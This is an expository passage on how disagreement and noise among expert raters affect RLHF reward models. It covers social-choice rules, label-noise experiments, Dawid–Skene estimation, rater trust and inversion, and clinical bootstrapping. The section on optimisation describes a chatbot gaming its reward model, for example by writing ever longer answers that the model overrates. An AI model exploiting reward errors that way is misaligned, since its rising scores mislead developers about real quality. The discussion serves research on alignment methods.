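*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the Bradley–Terry formula to Ernst Zermelo, who published it before Bradley and Terry. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same 60–40 split in an example with five people choosing among colours. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) adds that the conflict with majority voting cannot arise if the experts' choices follow the formula. The choices in the fever example don't follow it, because no set of three scores can reproduce a unanimous vote for B over C alongside 60–40 votes for A over each of them.

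B could be the right winner. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with both strong support and strong opposition. No paediatrician ranks B last, whereas 40% rank A last, so a cautious developer might choose B.

The role of C is harder to defend. If the developer removes C, A beats B 60–40 and comes first. If the developer instead draws pairs at random from whatever the chatbot writes, B comes first only when C makes up more than a fifth of the answers. Chatbots often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the winner can depend on how often the chatbot happened to suggest the emergency department, even if no paediatrician changes their opinion of A or B.

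Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority votes they win. A then comes first, but the reward model gets no information about the 40% who dissented.

Neither rule measures how much each answer would help. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for poor students. The information annoys these users slightly and would help poorer students a lot, but each user's comparison counts equally, so training makes the chatbot less likely to mention the grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from comparisons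 alone.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) guarantees a minimum average benefit when raters choose probabilistically, and that minimum depends on how sharply their choices follow the difference in benefit between answers. At a sharpness of 1, the Borda winner provides at least 85% of the best achievable average benefit, but at a sharpness of 5 the guarantee is only 16%. Hesitant raters are more informative because how often they choose an answer shows how much better they think it is, whereas the choices of a rater who always picks the slightly better answer show only the order.

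Mixed standards also affect reward models trained on real data. Anthropic's public dataset HH-RLHF combines comparisons from raters who judged which answer was more helpful with comparisons from raters who judged which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and a third on both. The combined data did not indicate which question the rater had answered. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4%, and the combined model 25%.

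### The same data from slips

Now suppose that all the paediatricians share one standard and rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. B and C both refer the parent to a professional, so they are easy to compare and every expert correctly prefers B. A recommends home care, which is hard to weigh against a referral, so the experts get 40% of the comparisons involving A wrong. The percentages are the same as in the table, and the reward model again ranks B first. This time it is clearly wrong, because every expert thinks A is best.

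Raters' slips can therefore change the reward model's ranking of answers when some pairs are harder to judge than others, even if the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that noise doesn't change the ranking if it has the same distribution for every answer. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that real noise doesn't meet this condition. Raters easily reject an answer that breaks an explicit instruction, but when one answer is more practical and another more empathetic, both can be reasonable and the labels vary more.

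A developer cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether the 40% are mistakes or reflect a competing school of thought. To find out, the developer would need the same experts to judge the pairs again.

### When the reward model is too simple

A reward model that cannot fit all the choices at once can reverse even a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, construct a case with one consistent judge and three answers. Each answer has two features, and the judge cares mostly about the second. One answer differs greatly from the other two in the first feature, and those two are almost identical. If the reward model has a limited total weight to divide between the features, it minimizes its loss by putting nearly all the weight on the first. It then ranks the distant answer correctly against the other two but puts those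 two in the wrong order.

Disagreement among judges can impose a similar limit, because any large score gap on a disputed pair contradicts some of the labels. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) found that reward models that add up weighted features can contradict the majority, even when every pair is compared equally often. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible formulas and small neural networks can still reverse a unanimous preference. They also show that the additive model respects unanimous preferences, though not always majority ones, if comparisons are spread evenly over all the ways answers can differ. The failures occur in constructed examples, which don't show how common the problem is in reward models with billions of parameters.

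### How agreement limits measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model on expert choices held back from training, so errors in those choices limit how accurate the model can appear. Suppose that two experts agree on 75% of pairs and err independently, each being right with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.75

The solution above one half is q = 0.854, so each expert is right about 85% of the time. A perfect reward model would match only 85% of an expert's labels. A model as accurate as the experts would match 75%, and a model that matches 80% is right about 92% of the time. For HealthBench's 78% agreement, the same calculation gives physicians an accuracy of 87%.

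All of this assumes that the experts' errors are independent. Without that assumption, 75% agreement shows only that their average accuracy is between 12.5% and 87.5%, because exactly one expert is right in each case where they disagree, and both could be wrong, or both right, in every case where they agree.

Errors can be correlated because some pairs are harder than others. If experts are always right about half the pairs and guess on the other half, they also agree 75% of the time, but their accuracy is 75% instead of the 85% that independent errors would imply. The previous section gave evidence that physicians disagree more about answers of middling quality, which suggests that this happens to some degree.

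Shared bias is worse because it also affects the labels used to test the model. Suppose a profession's standard view is wrong on 20% of pairs, and each expert independently follows it 85% of the time. Agreement is still 75%, but the experts are right only 71% of the time. A reward model that has learned the standard view perfectly will match 85% of their labels, although it is right on only 80% of pairs, while a model that is right on every pair will match only 71%. A developer who compares the two on held-out labels will choose the one with the profession's mistakes.

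The ceiling can also reveal doubtful noise estimates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. If those errors were random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of the labels. But Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a helpfulness model that matched 72.6% of the held-out helpfulness labels. Either the estimate is too high for that part of the data, or many of the supposed errors follow a pattern that a reward model can learn.

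### Experiments with wrong labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong labels affect the finished system. They trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote eight summaries or replies for each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs by the true scores, made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, and trained the smaller model on the labelled pairs with DPO. They then measured its win rate, which is how often its new answers had a higher true score than its old ones.

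When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This roughly matches the flip formula, in which the useful signal is proportional to 1 − 2ε. Going from 10% to 20% wrong labels removes a quarter of the remaining signal, but going from 40% to 50% removes all of it. Training still helped at 45% and became slightly harmful at 50%.

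Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of labeling error: random flips, flips that were more likely for close pairs, and mistakes in estimating each answer's quality. All three did similar damage at the same rate, so the researchers concluded that the rate of error matters, not the type. That conclusion is too broad for expert raters, because in all three cases the better answer in a pair is still more likely to win. The experiment therefore leaves out raters who hold conflicting standards or share a bias. The paper even gives domain experts' preferences as an example of the true preferences that noisy labels depart from.

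Newer tests also find that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark where guessing scores 50%. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% when half the labels were random, and 53.2% when all were. About half of random labels still favor the right response, so randomizing half the labels is more like flipping 25% of them than 50%.

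Accuracy is a poor measure of how much disagreement damages a reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and measured the effect on two reward models. With 10% swapped, the smaller model lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. Its average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% were swapped, and the larger model's halved at 33%. These results lie on either side of the 25% that the flip formula gives for small gaps; for large gaps, the formula gives a lower percentage. Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which answer scores higher, and random swaps mostly preserve that order.

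As the labels got worse, the scores also depended more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Swapping half the labels reduces them to pure noise, but the reward model trained on them still favored longer answers, a preference no rater had intended.

Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest score gaps or those with the smallest. Swapping the clear cases left most of the signal intact, whereas swapping the close ones nearly destroyed it. Experts disagree most about close cases, but they would split roughly evenly on pairs they find difficult, while Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. The experiment is therefore a better model of a profession that is consistently wrong about close cases than of one that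 is unsure about them.

### Eleven intensive-care consultants

These experiments used artificial errors. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used real disagreement and trained a separate model on each expert's ratings. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the same 60 intensive-care records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). The records contained six measurements, including heart rate, blood pressure and doses of two drugs. The models were classifiers that predicted these ratings, not reward models, but they show what a model learns from one expert.

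The researchers then ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from another database. Half came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died there. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Agreement was higher for the patients who died (Fleiss's kappa 0.267) than for those who left alive (0.174).

Some of the disagreement came from the consultants' consistent habits. One gave the middle rating, C, to 3% of the training records, and another gave it to 37%. Models reproduced both consultants' ratings well, so neither was rating at random. On the new records, the first consultant's model gave a C to 1% and the second's to 13%, and the kappa between the two models was 0.27. Choosing a different consultant would have produced a noticeably different system.

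Combining all eleven consultants' ratings by majority vote did not produce a better model. A model trained on those majority ratings scored 0.254 on the new records, compared with 0.438 when the majority included only consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well. Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether a model can learn an expert's ratings before seeking a consensus.

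The scoring weakens this conclusion. A prediction counted as correct only if it was A for a patient who left alive or E for one who died, so rating a patient B an hour before they left alive counted as an error. Since half the patients left alive, a model that rated everyone A would have scored 0.50 and beaten both. The majority vote may have done badly mainly because it avoided extreme ratings. Learnable ratings can also be wrong, because a consultant who applies a simple but mistaken rule is easy to imitate. Across the eleven models, the correlation between learnability and performance on new records was 0.51 in this test, but −0.51 in one version of a later test that used five hours of data per patient.

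### Why optimisation finds the errors

A reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. If the developer has the chatbot write 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer is likely to be good, but the reward model is also likely to overrate it. If quality and error vary equally and independently among the answers, half of that answer's apparent advantage will be error.

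In that simple case, true quality still improves, but more slowly than the score. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it changes what the chatbot writes. As training raises the score, the answers become less like those the experts judged, and the reward model's errors on them can be much larger. For example, if the reward model slightly overrates long answers, the chatbot can keep raising its score by writing answers longer than any the experts rated.

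Halpern and colleagues give the formula for an ideally optimised chatbot. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(strength × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Strength is higher when the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot is lower. Suppose that experts prefer one answer to another by 55% to 45%, a score gap of 0.2, and that the chatbot originally gives both equally often. At a strength of 1, it will give the preferred answer 55% of the time. At 10 it will do so 88% of the time, and at 30 almost always, even though only a slim majority of the experts preferred that answer. An error of 0.2 in the scores would have the same effect.

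When raters' slips shrink the differences between scores, a developer can restore the influence of the true differences by optimising harder. But this also increases the influence of errors that come from having too few comparisons, because the slips did not shrink those errors.

To test selection directly, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Reward models trained on swapped labels picked the best answer from groups of increasing size, and a reward model trained on the original labels then evaluated the picks. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, yet the faulty reward model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers. A developer watching only those scores would have thought the picks were improving. The test would miss any mistake that the original raters shared, because the evaluating model was trained on their labels.

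## Ways to combine the judgements of several experts

Optimisation magnifies a reward model's remaining errors, so developers have a reason to remove errors from the labels before training. If several experts judged each answer, combining their judgements is one way to do this. Every method of combining them relies on an assumption about why the experts differ, and the simplest methods rely on the strongest assumptions.

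### Averages and majority votes

An average gives every expert equal weight and treats their differences as errors that will cancel out. It works well when that is true. Suppose three paediatricians each judge correctly 80% of the time whether an answer is safe, and they err independently. The majority is right if all three are right (0.8³, or 51.2%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%), a total of 89.6%. A majority of five would be right 94.2% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument for majority decisions in 1785. The effect reverses when each expert is right less than half the time. If a misleading question cuts each paediatrician's accuracy to 40%, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five only 31.7%.

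Recording only the majority choice also discards the size of the majority. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that Bradley–Terry reward models fail to distinguish a unanimous choice from a majority choice among people who disagree. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues) similarly criticises direct preference optimisation for typically treating contested and unanimous pairs alike. A developer can keep some of this information by training on the share of votes instead of the winner, so a 3–2 vote becomes a target of 60%.

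The final score depends on how the experts' scores are combined. If three clinicians score an answer to a suicidal user 4, 4 and 1, the mean is 3, the median is 4 and the minimum is 1. A developer who uses the median ignores the clinician who saw a danger, but using the minimum would let any single clinician veto an answer. Jafari and colleagues call aggregation a policy choice because it determines which errors the AI system will make and which patients will bear the risk.

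### Discussion until the experts agree

In adjudication, experts discuss the answers they rated differently, and a senior colleague may decide if they can't agree. The assumption that discussion will lead to a better rating is reasonable when the disagreement comes from a slip or a missed fact. For example, one paediatrician can point out that the child is four years old, not four months. At $100 an hour each, a ten-minute discussion among three experts costs about $50, so developers can afford it for disputed answers but not for every answer.

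When experts discuss a case to agree on a label, the most senior or stubborn one may prevail without being right. The Delphi method, which researchers often use to write clinical guidelines, reduces this risk by having experts revise their ratings over several rounds after reading each other's reasons, which are kept anonymous. But anonymity doesn't help if the experts disagree about what a chatbot should do, and the final label may then be a compromise that none of them would defend. Developers should at least keep the original ratings, because agreement after a discussion doesn't show how far the experts agreed before it.

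Jafari and colleagues propose measuring reliability on each scale first and combining ratings in the standard way only where reliability is adequate. This is good advice, but none of their own eight scales would meet that standard. Even on the most reliable scale, active listening, averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the reliability only to 0.556.

### Estimating each expert's error rates

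Averages and votes count a careless expert as much as a careful one. If developers knew how often each expert was wrong, they could weight the votes accordingly. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate these error rates without knowing the correct answers, for medical records in which several clinicians had noted the same fact about a patient. Their method alternates between estimating the correct labels and estimating the experts' error rates.

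Suppose three experts, X, Y and Z, label 40 answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows the 20 answers that a majority called unsafe. The labels for the other 20 are the same, but with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped.

| X | Y | Z | Number of answers | Chance of being unsafe after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 10 | 99.6% |
| unsafe | unsafe | safe | 5 | 96.2% |
| unsafe | safe | unsafe | 4 | 93.4% |
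| safe | unsafe | unsafe | 1 | 38.7% |

The algorithm starts by treating the majority's label as correct. By that standard, X labels 19 of the 20 unsafe answers correctly, Y 16 and Z 15. By symmetry, the counts are the same for safe answers, so the first estimates of accuracy are 95% for X, 80% for Y and 75% for Z.

The next step uses these estimates to reconsider each answer, including the one that X called safe and Y and Z called unsafe. If that answer is unsafe, X was wrong and Y and Z were right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.030. If it is safe, X was right and Y and Z were wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0475. Safe and unsafe answers are equally common here, so the probability that this answer is unsafe is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.0475), or 38.7%. The algorithm now favours X's judgement over the majority's.

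In the next round, the algorithm counts the experts' errors again, weighting each possible correct answer by its new probability. X's estimated accuracy rises to 95.6%, while Y's falls to 77.1% and Z's to 71.4%. Further rounds continue in the same direction until X's estimate reaches 100%, and the method then copies X's answers.

Expert X agrees with expert Y on 75% of the answers and with expert Z on 70%, but Y and Z agree on only 55%, barely better than chance. If the experts err independently, the best explanation is that X is right and the other two are less accurate. This conclusion is risky with only 40 answers, because it would change if the experts had judged two or three of them differently. Developers can make the estimate more cautious by starting each expert's record with a few imaginary right and wrong judgements.

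Vikas Raykar and colleagues extended the method in *Learning from Crowds* (2010) by training a classifier at the same time. Its prediction for an answer counts as further evidence about the correct label, which helps when few experts have seen that answer. *RE-PO* (2025) similarly alternates between estimating the probability that each preference label is correct and training a chatbot with those probabilities as weights.

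### What error rates cannot reveal

The Dawid–Skene method requires experts' errors to be roughly independent given the correct label. Suppose X is right 90% of the time, while Y and Z, who trained in the same clinic, always give the same label and are right 70% of the time. Y and Z form the majority on every answer, so the algorithm initially estimates their accuracy at 100%, and later iterations don't change that. It estimates X's accuracy from how often X agrees with them, which is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, so the most accurate expert gets the lowest rating.

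The method also cannot distinguish a mistaken majority from a correct one. In the worked example, accuracies of 95%, 80% and 75% predict the same pattern of labels as accuracies of 5%, 20% and 25% with every true label reversed. The algorithm reaches the first solution only because it starts from the majority vote. If most doctors learned an outdated dose, the method will rate the few who know the new one as unreliable and give their labels less weight.

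Only outside information can correct this. A developer can mix in answers whose correctness is known from a clinical trial or a later court ruling, and use them to estimate the experts' error rates. But an expert may do well on such answers and badly on the open questions the developer hired her to judge. Error rates may also change with the AI system that wrote the answers. Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists' scores for boundaries differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.92 points on GPT-5's answers and 0.76 on Grok-4's.

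### Weighting and choosing experts in reward learning

Reward models can allow for differences between experts with one extra number in the Bradley–Terry formula. This is the rationality parameter, written β, which multiplies the difference in score, d:

P(expert picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

An expert with a β of 1 follows the usual formula and picks an answer that is one point better 73% of the time. With a β of 3 she picks it 95% of the time, and with a β of 0 she chooses at random.

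A high error rate suits experts who sometimes click the wrong button, while a low β suits those who struggle with close calls. An expert with a 20% error rate picks the worse answer in a fifth of pairs, however obvious the choice is. An expert with a β of 0.5 does little better than chance (56%) when the answers' scores differ by half a point, but picks the better answer 92% of the time when they differ by five points.

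In an early study of the idea, *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on the question as well as the teacher, as it would for a cardiologist who knows little about skin. They trained simulated robots on comparisons by four simulated teachers, each an expert on one range of behaviour. A walking robot earned an average of 259 points when the algorithm picked a teacher at random for each comparison, and 890 when it always picked the most expert teacher. On a pole-balancing task the scores were 396 and 756, but they varied so much over the five runs that the gain is less certain.

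The algorithm in that experiment was given every teacher's level of expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that developers don't have this information about real people. All four teachers were also unreliable on comparisons that fell between their specialties. The same problem could arise if a developer sends a question about a heart drug in pregnancy to only a cardiologist or only an obstetrician.

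A less reliable expert can be more useful to ask than the most reliable one, because her mistakes help to show how much better one answer is than another. The algorithm in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) therefore asks the teacher whose reply it calculates should most improve the current estimate of the reward. It also assumes that every teacher's β is known in advance and that mistakes follow the formula exactly. But a real expert who is often wrong may have a consistent bias, and her mistakes would then be misleading about how much better one answer is.

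More recent methods try to estimate reliability from the data. *Reliability-Aware Preference Learning for LLM Reward Models* (2025), by Shivam Singhal, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan, estimates it for each judgement instead of each person, according to the summary in Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. Judgements that seem more reliable then get more weight in training the reward model, so the same doctor's judgement could count for more on an easy comparison than on a hard one.

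Hosseini and colleagues estimate one number per expert, which they call trust. It works like β but can be negative. Training uses an expert's choices as given when the number is positive, gives them almost no weight when it is near zero and reverses them when it is negative. The number rises if the expert tends to prefer the options that the reward model already scores higher, and falls below zero if she tends to prefer those it scores lower.

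This is circular, because the reward model learns from the same experts it is used to judge. Reversing every score and every expert's trust fits the choices equally well, just as reversing every label does in the Dawid–Skene method. Hosseini and colleagues choose between the two solutions by starting all scores at zero and trusting all experts equally, so that the majority determines which way the scores first move. They tested this 200 times on simulated experts, some of whom chose at random or systematically preferred the worse option. The table shows how often the scores ended up in the right direction.

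| Simulated experts | Scores start at zero | Scores start at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten simulated experts, the method recovered the right direction in about 99% of runs whenever reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, and in about half of runs when the two groups were equal in size.

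In tests on simulated robots, it also did better than methods that treat all experts alike or filter out suspicious comparisons. With one reversed expert in four, a robot arm learned to sweep an object into place about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as with the best competing method. Hosseini and colleagues also tried a version of the Dawid–Skene method on the walking robot. It learned more slowly than this method and reached about 850 points, compared with 950. The experts in all these experiments were computer programs, and the reversed ones were programmed to oppose the true reward, so the experiments don't show how often such people exist or whether the method would recognise them among doctors.

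### When to invert an expert's choices

Inverting an expert's judgements is justified when the recorded judgements are the opposite of what she means. She may have read a scale backwards, taking 1 as the best score, or the software may have swapped two buttons. Reversing the choices of someone who deliberately picks the worse answer every time would also give the developer useful information. In one experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, replacing one of three experts who chose at random with one whose choices were reversed raised the walking robot's score from 263 to 533 after 500 comparisons, because a reversed expert at least knows which option is better.

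An expert with a legitimate minority view can look like a reversed expert. In the previous section's example, 60% of paediatricians rank home care first, a call to a nurse second and the emergency department last. The other 40% rank the nurse first, the emergency department second and home care last. Suppose the reward model has adopted the majority's ranking, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. A paediatrician in the minority agrees with the model that the nurse is better than the emergency department, a gap of one point. She disagrees about home care and the nurse, a gap of one, and about home care and the emergency department, a gap of two. If she judges each pair equally often, her disagreements outweigh her agreement by two points, and the method pushes the trust assigned to her below zero.

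The trust method then reverses her choices, including her preference for the nurse over the emergency department, which every paediatrician in the example shares. Averaging would at least have counted her vote as she cast it. The trust method instead treats the choices of the 40% as evidence for the majority's view of home care and against a view that both schools hold.

A method that only reduces raters' weights does less damage, but it can also suppress the judgements of an expert who disagrees for a coherent reason. Psychiatrist C gave nearly every answer a 2 on boundaries, so C's scores hardly varied with those of the other two raters. A Dawid–Skene analysis would treat C's scores as almost uninformative, although C was applying a strict rule about disclosing that the user is talking to an AI system.

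Developers who work with named professionals can usually show an expert a few of her reversed choices and ask what she meant, rather than infer the reason from statistics. If she misread the scale, she can correct her ratings, and if she explains a clinical principle, the developer has learned that the question is contested. Automatic inversion makes more sense with thousands of anonymous raters, who can't be questioned individually, and even then only after a check against answers known to be right.

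### Removing raters who contradict themselves

Another approach is to judge raters by their own consistency. An expert who always applies an unpopular standard would pass this test but might fail one based on agreement with her colleagues. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. This changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper does not describe the raters as professional experts.

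Individual raters could contradict themselves sharply. One rater gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and a score of 0 to the same request in different words. In a second dataset, PRISM, a rater scored an identical exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this as the shift caused by filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that, 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The scale could also explain the difference, because a rater who gives every prompt 100 never contradicts herself, while one who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary in both directions.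 Filtering may therefore remove raters who make finer distinctions and keep those who rate everything as dangerous.

Ghafouri and colleagues' main measure of inconsistency has a related problem. It counts two ratings as inconsistent if the same person scored two similar prompts at least 15 points apart. But four of the seven pairs of prompts in PluriHarms differed in how harmful they were, so a rater could be counted as inconsistent for correctly noticing the difference. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

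Some contradictions also have more to do with the question than with the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the content, such as a greeting, gave people no real basis for a preference. Another 14 involved questions that people could reasonably approach in more than one way, such as whether a neutral reply about a celebrity is balanced or evasive. Developers can remove the greetings and clarify the other questions without dismissing any raters.

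Consistent experts can also be inaccurate. An expert who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a repeat test even if the developer meant "reassuring". Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering improves a reward model, because they measured its effect on the labels and not on a trained system.

### Distributions and juries

A developer can train a model to predict the distribution of the experts' judgements instead of reducing them to one label. For example, the model might predict that 60% of paediatricians would rank the advice about home care first and 40% would rank it last. Siththaranjan and colleagues address hidden context in this way, using a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign either that the experts disagree, which an average score would hide, or that the model is uncertain.

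*Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, describes a system that predicts how each rater would label a new item. The developer specifies the composition of a jury, the system draws raters who fit it, and their predicted votes decide the label. For the fever question, a developer might reserve four seats for emergency physicians, four for family doctors and four for paediatricians. The developer could later give family doctors more influence by adding seats for them, without collecting new ratings. In a simple majority vote among all the raters, by contrast, the balance of views depends on who accepted the work.

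A simulated jury depends on accurate predictions of how individual people would judge, which may be hard to get from a small panel. Lin and colleagues' best method matched individual experts' scores only about a third of the time. A large jury can still be accurate if the errors in predicting its members cancel out, but not if the model makes the same error for a whole group. A system could also fill four seats with simulated versions of the only emergency physician in its data, which would make one person's opinion look like a group's.

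Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each answer, so the developer has to reduce the distribution of experts' scores to one number. They can train on the average, or on a low score that only a few experts would go below, which makes the chatbot more cautious. Jafari and colleagues suggest also using disagreement between experts while the chatbot is in use, so that a contested subject triggers more conservative behaviour or review by a person. For a suicidal user, that might mean a human counsellor. But they warn that cutting off a supportive conversation too readily may do the most harm to people who have no other access to care.

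### Stating a framework before rating

The largest change that Jafari and colleagues propose is to have experts state their professional framework before they rate anything. One psychiatrist might say that she puts avoiding harm first, and another that he cares most about whether the user seeks help. The developer then keeps ratings from different frameworks separate instead of averaging them. If two psychiatrists with the same framework disagree about an answer, the cause is more likely to be a mistake, a close call or a detail that one of them imagined than a difference in principle.

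Declaring a framework in advance also avoids a weakness of their own study, in which the psychiatrists explained their outlooks only after rating. But people may not rate as they say they will, and broad declarations can hide differences. Psychiatrist B's scores for empathy and boundaries were strongly correlated (0.90), while C's were nearly unrelated (0.05). A developer could not have predicted this from either psychiatrist's stated outlook.

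Several experts would have to rate each answer from within each framework. If psychiatrists who shared a framework agreed no better than the original panel did, reaching a reliability of 0.75 would still take nine per framework, or 27 for three frameworks. They might well agree better, and the developer would then need fewer, but finding out would require an experiment with more than one psychiatrist per framework.

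The developer must then choose which framework the chatbot will follow. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a crisis hotline could give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't choose this way, because the next user may be casually curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. Strict rules about the limits of an AI system may protect people from relying on it too much, but they may also drive away those who can't afford a therapist. Jafari and colleagues would like systems to recognise the situation during a conversation and switch frameworks, which they describe as an open problem. Until it is solved, a developer who follows their proposal has to pick a default and can no longer present it as simply what the experts said.

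## What a model of an expert improves and what it inherits

A reward model eventually replaces the experts it learned from as the judge. Psychologists have studied this kind of replacement since the 1960s, using simple equations instead of language models. They found that an equation fitted to a professional's judgements often predicts outcomes slightly better than the professional does, because it applies the professional's rules consistently, though it also repeats every mistake in those rules.

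### Formulas against clinicians

This research grew out of an older dispute about whether clinicians or formulas make better predictions. These formulas are fitted to outcomes. To predict how applicants will do at university, for example, a statistician finds the weights for test scores and school grades that best predict the results of earlier students. Paul Meehl compared the two approaches in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). According to Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), he summarised 20 studies and concluded that formulas led to better decisions. In several of the studies, the clinicians did no better even when they had information the formula lacked. A later review of 136 studies in medicine and psychology found that formulas were usually at least as accurate as people.

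The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave an explanation in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Experts are good at knowing what to look for and whether it is a good or bad sign, but much worse at combining several such facts into one judgement. A paediatrician knows that a stiff neck and a refusal to drink are both worrying, but a calculator is better at weighing six such signs the same way for every child, from the start of a shift to the end.

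### Fitting a formula to the judge

Fitting a formula of Meehl's kind requires known outcomes, which are often unavailable. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide but only occasionally learns what happened. A chatbot developer is in much the same position. Goldberg's solution was to fit the formula to the psychologist's estimates instead. Psychologists call this method bootstrapping, though it is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique of that name. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes it as regressing an expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. A reward model is also fitted to people's judgments, but with a far more flexible formula.

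Goldberg tested the method on a task with known answers. He used the personality test results of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, who had all been clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Each result consisted of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated all the patients from those scores alone, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

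The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The improvement was small, but 86% of the models did better than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still did better.

Dawes did a similar study of graduate admissions in 1971. Professors in the University of Oregon's psychology department rated 111 students who had entered the programme between 1964 and 1967. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the professors' later ratings. The ratings from a model of the committee, based on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college, correlated 0.25 with the professors' ratings.

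These well-known figures are less certain than they may seem. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could assess its ratings for only 23 students. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.19 runs from −0.24 to 0.56. All the students had also been admitted, so nobody could observe whether the committee was right about the applicants it thought worst and rejected.

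Dawes's review puts both studies alongside three others. The table shows average correlations with the right answer.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
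| Professors' ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

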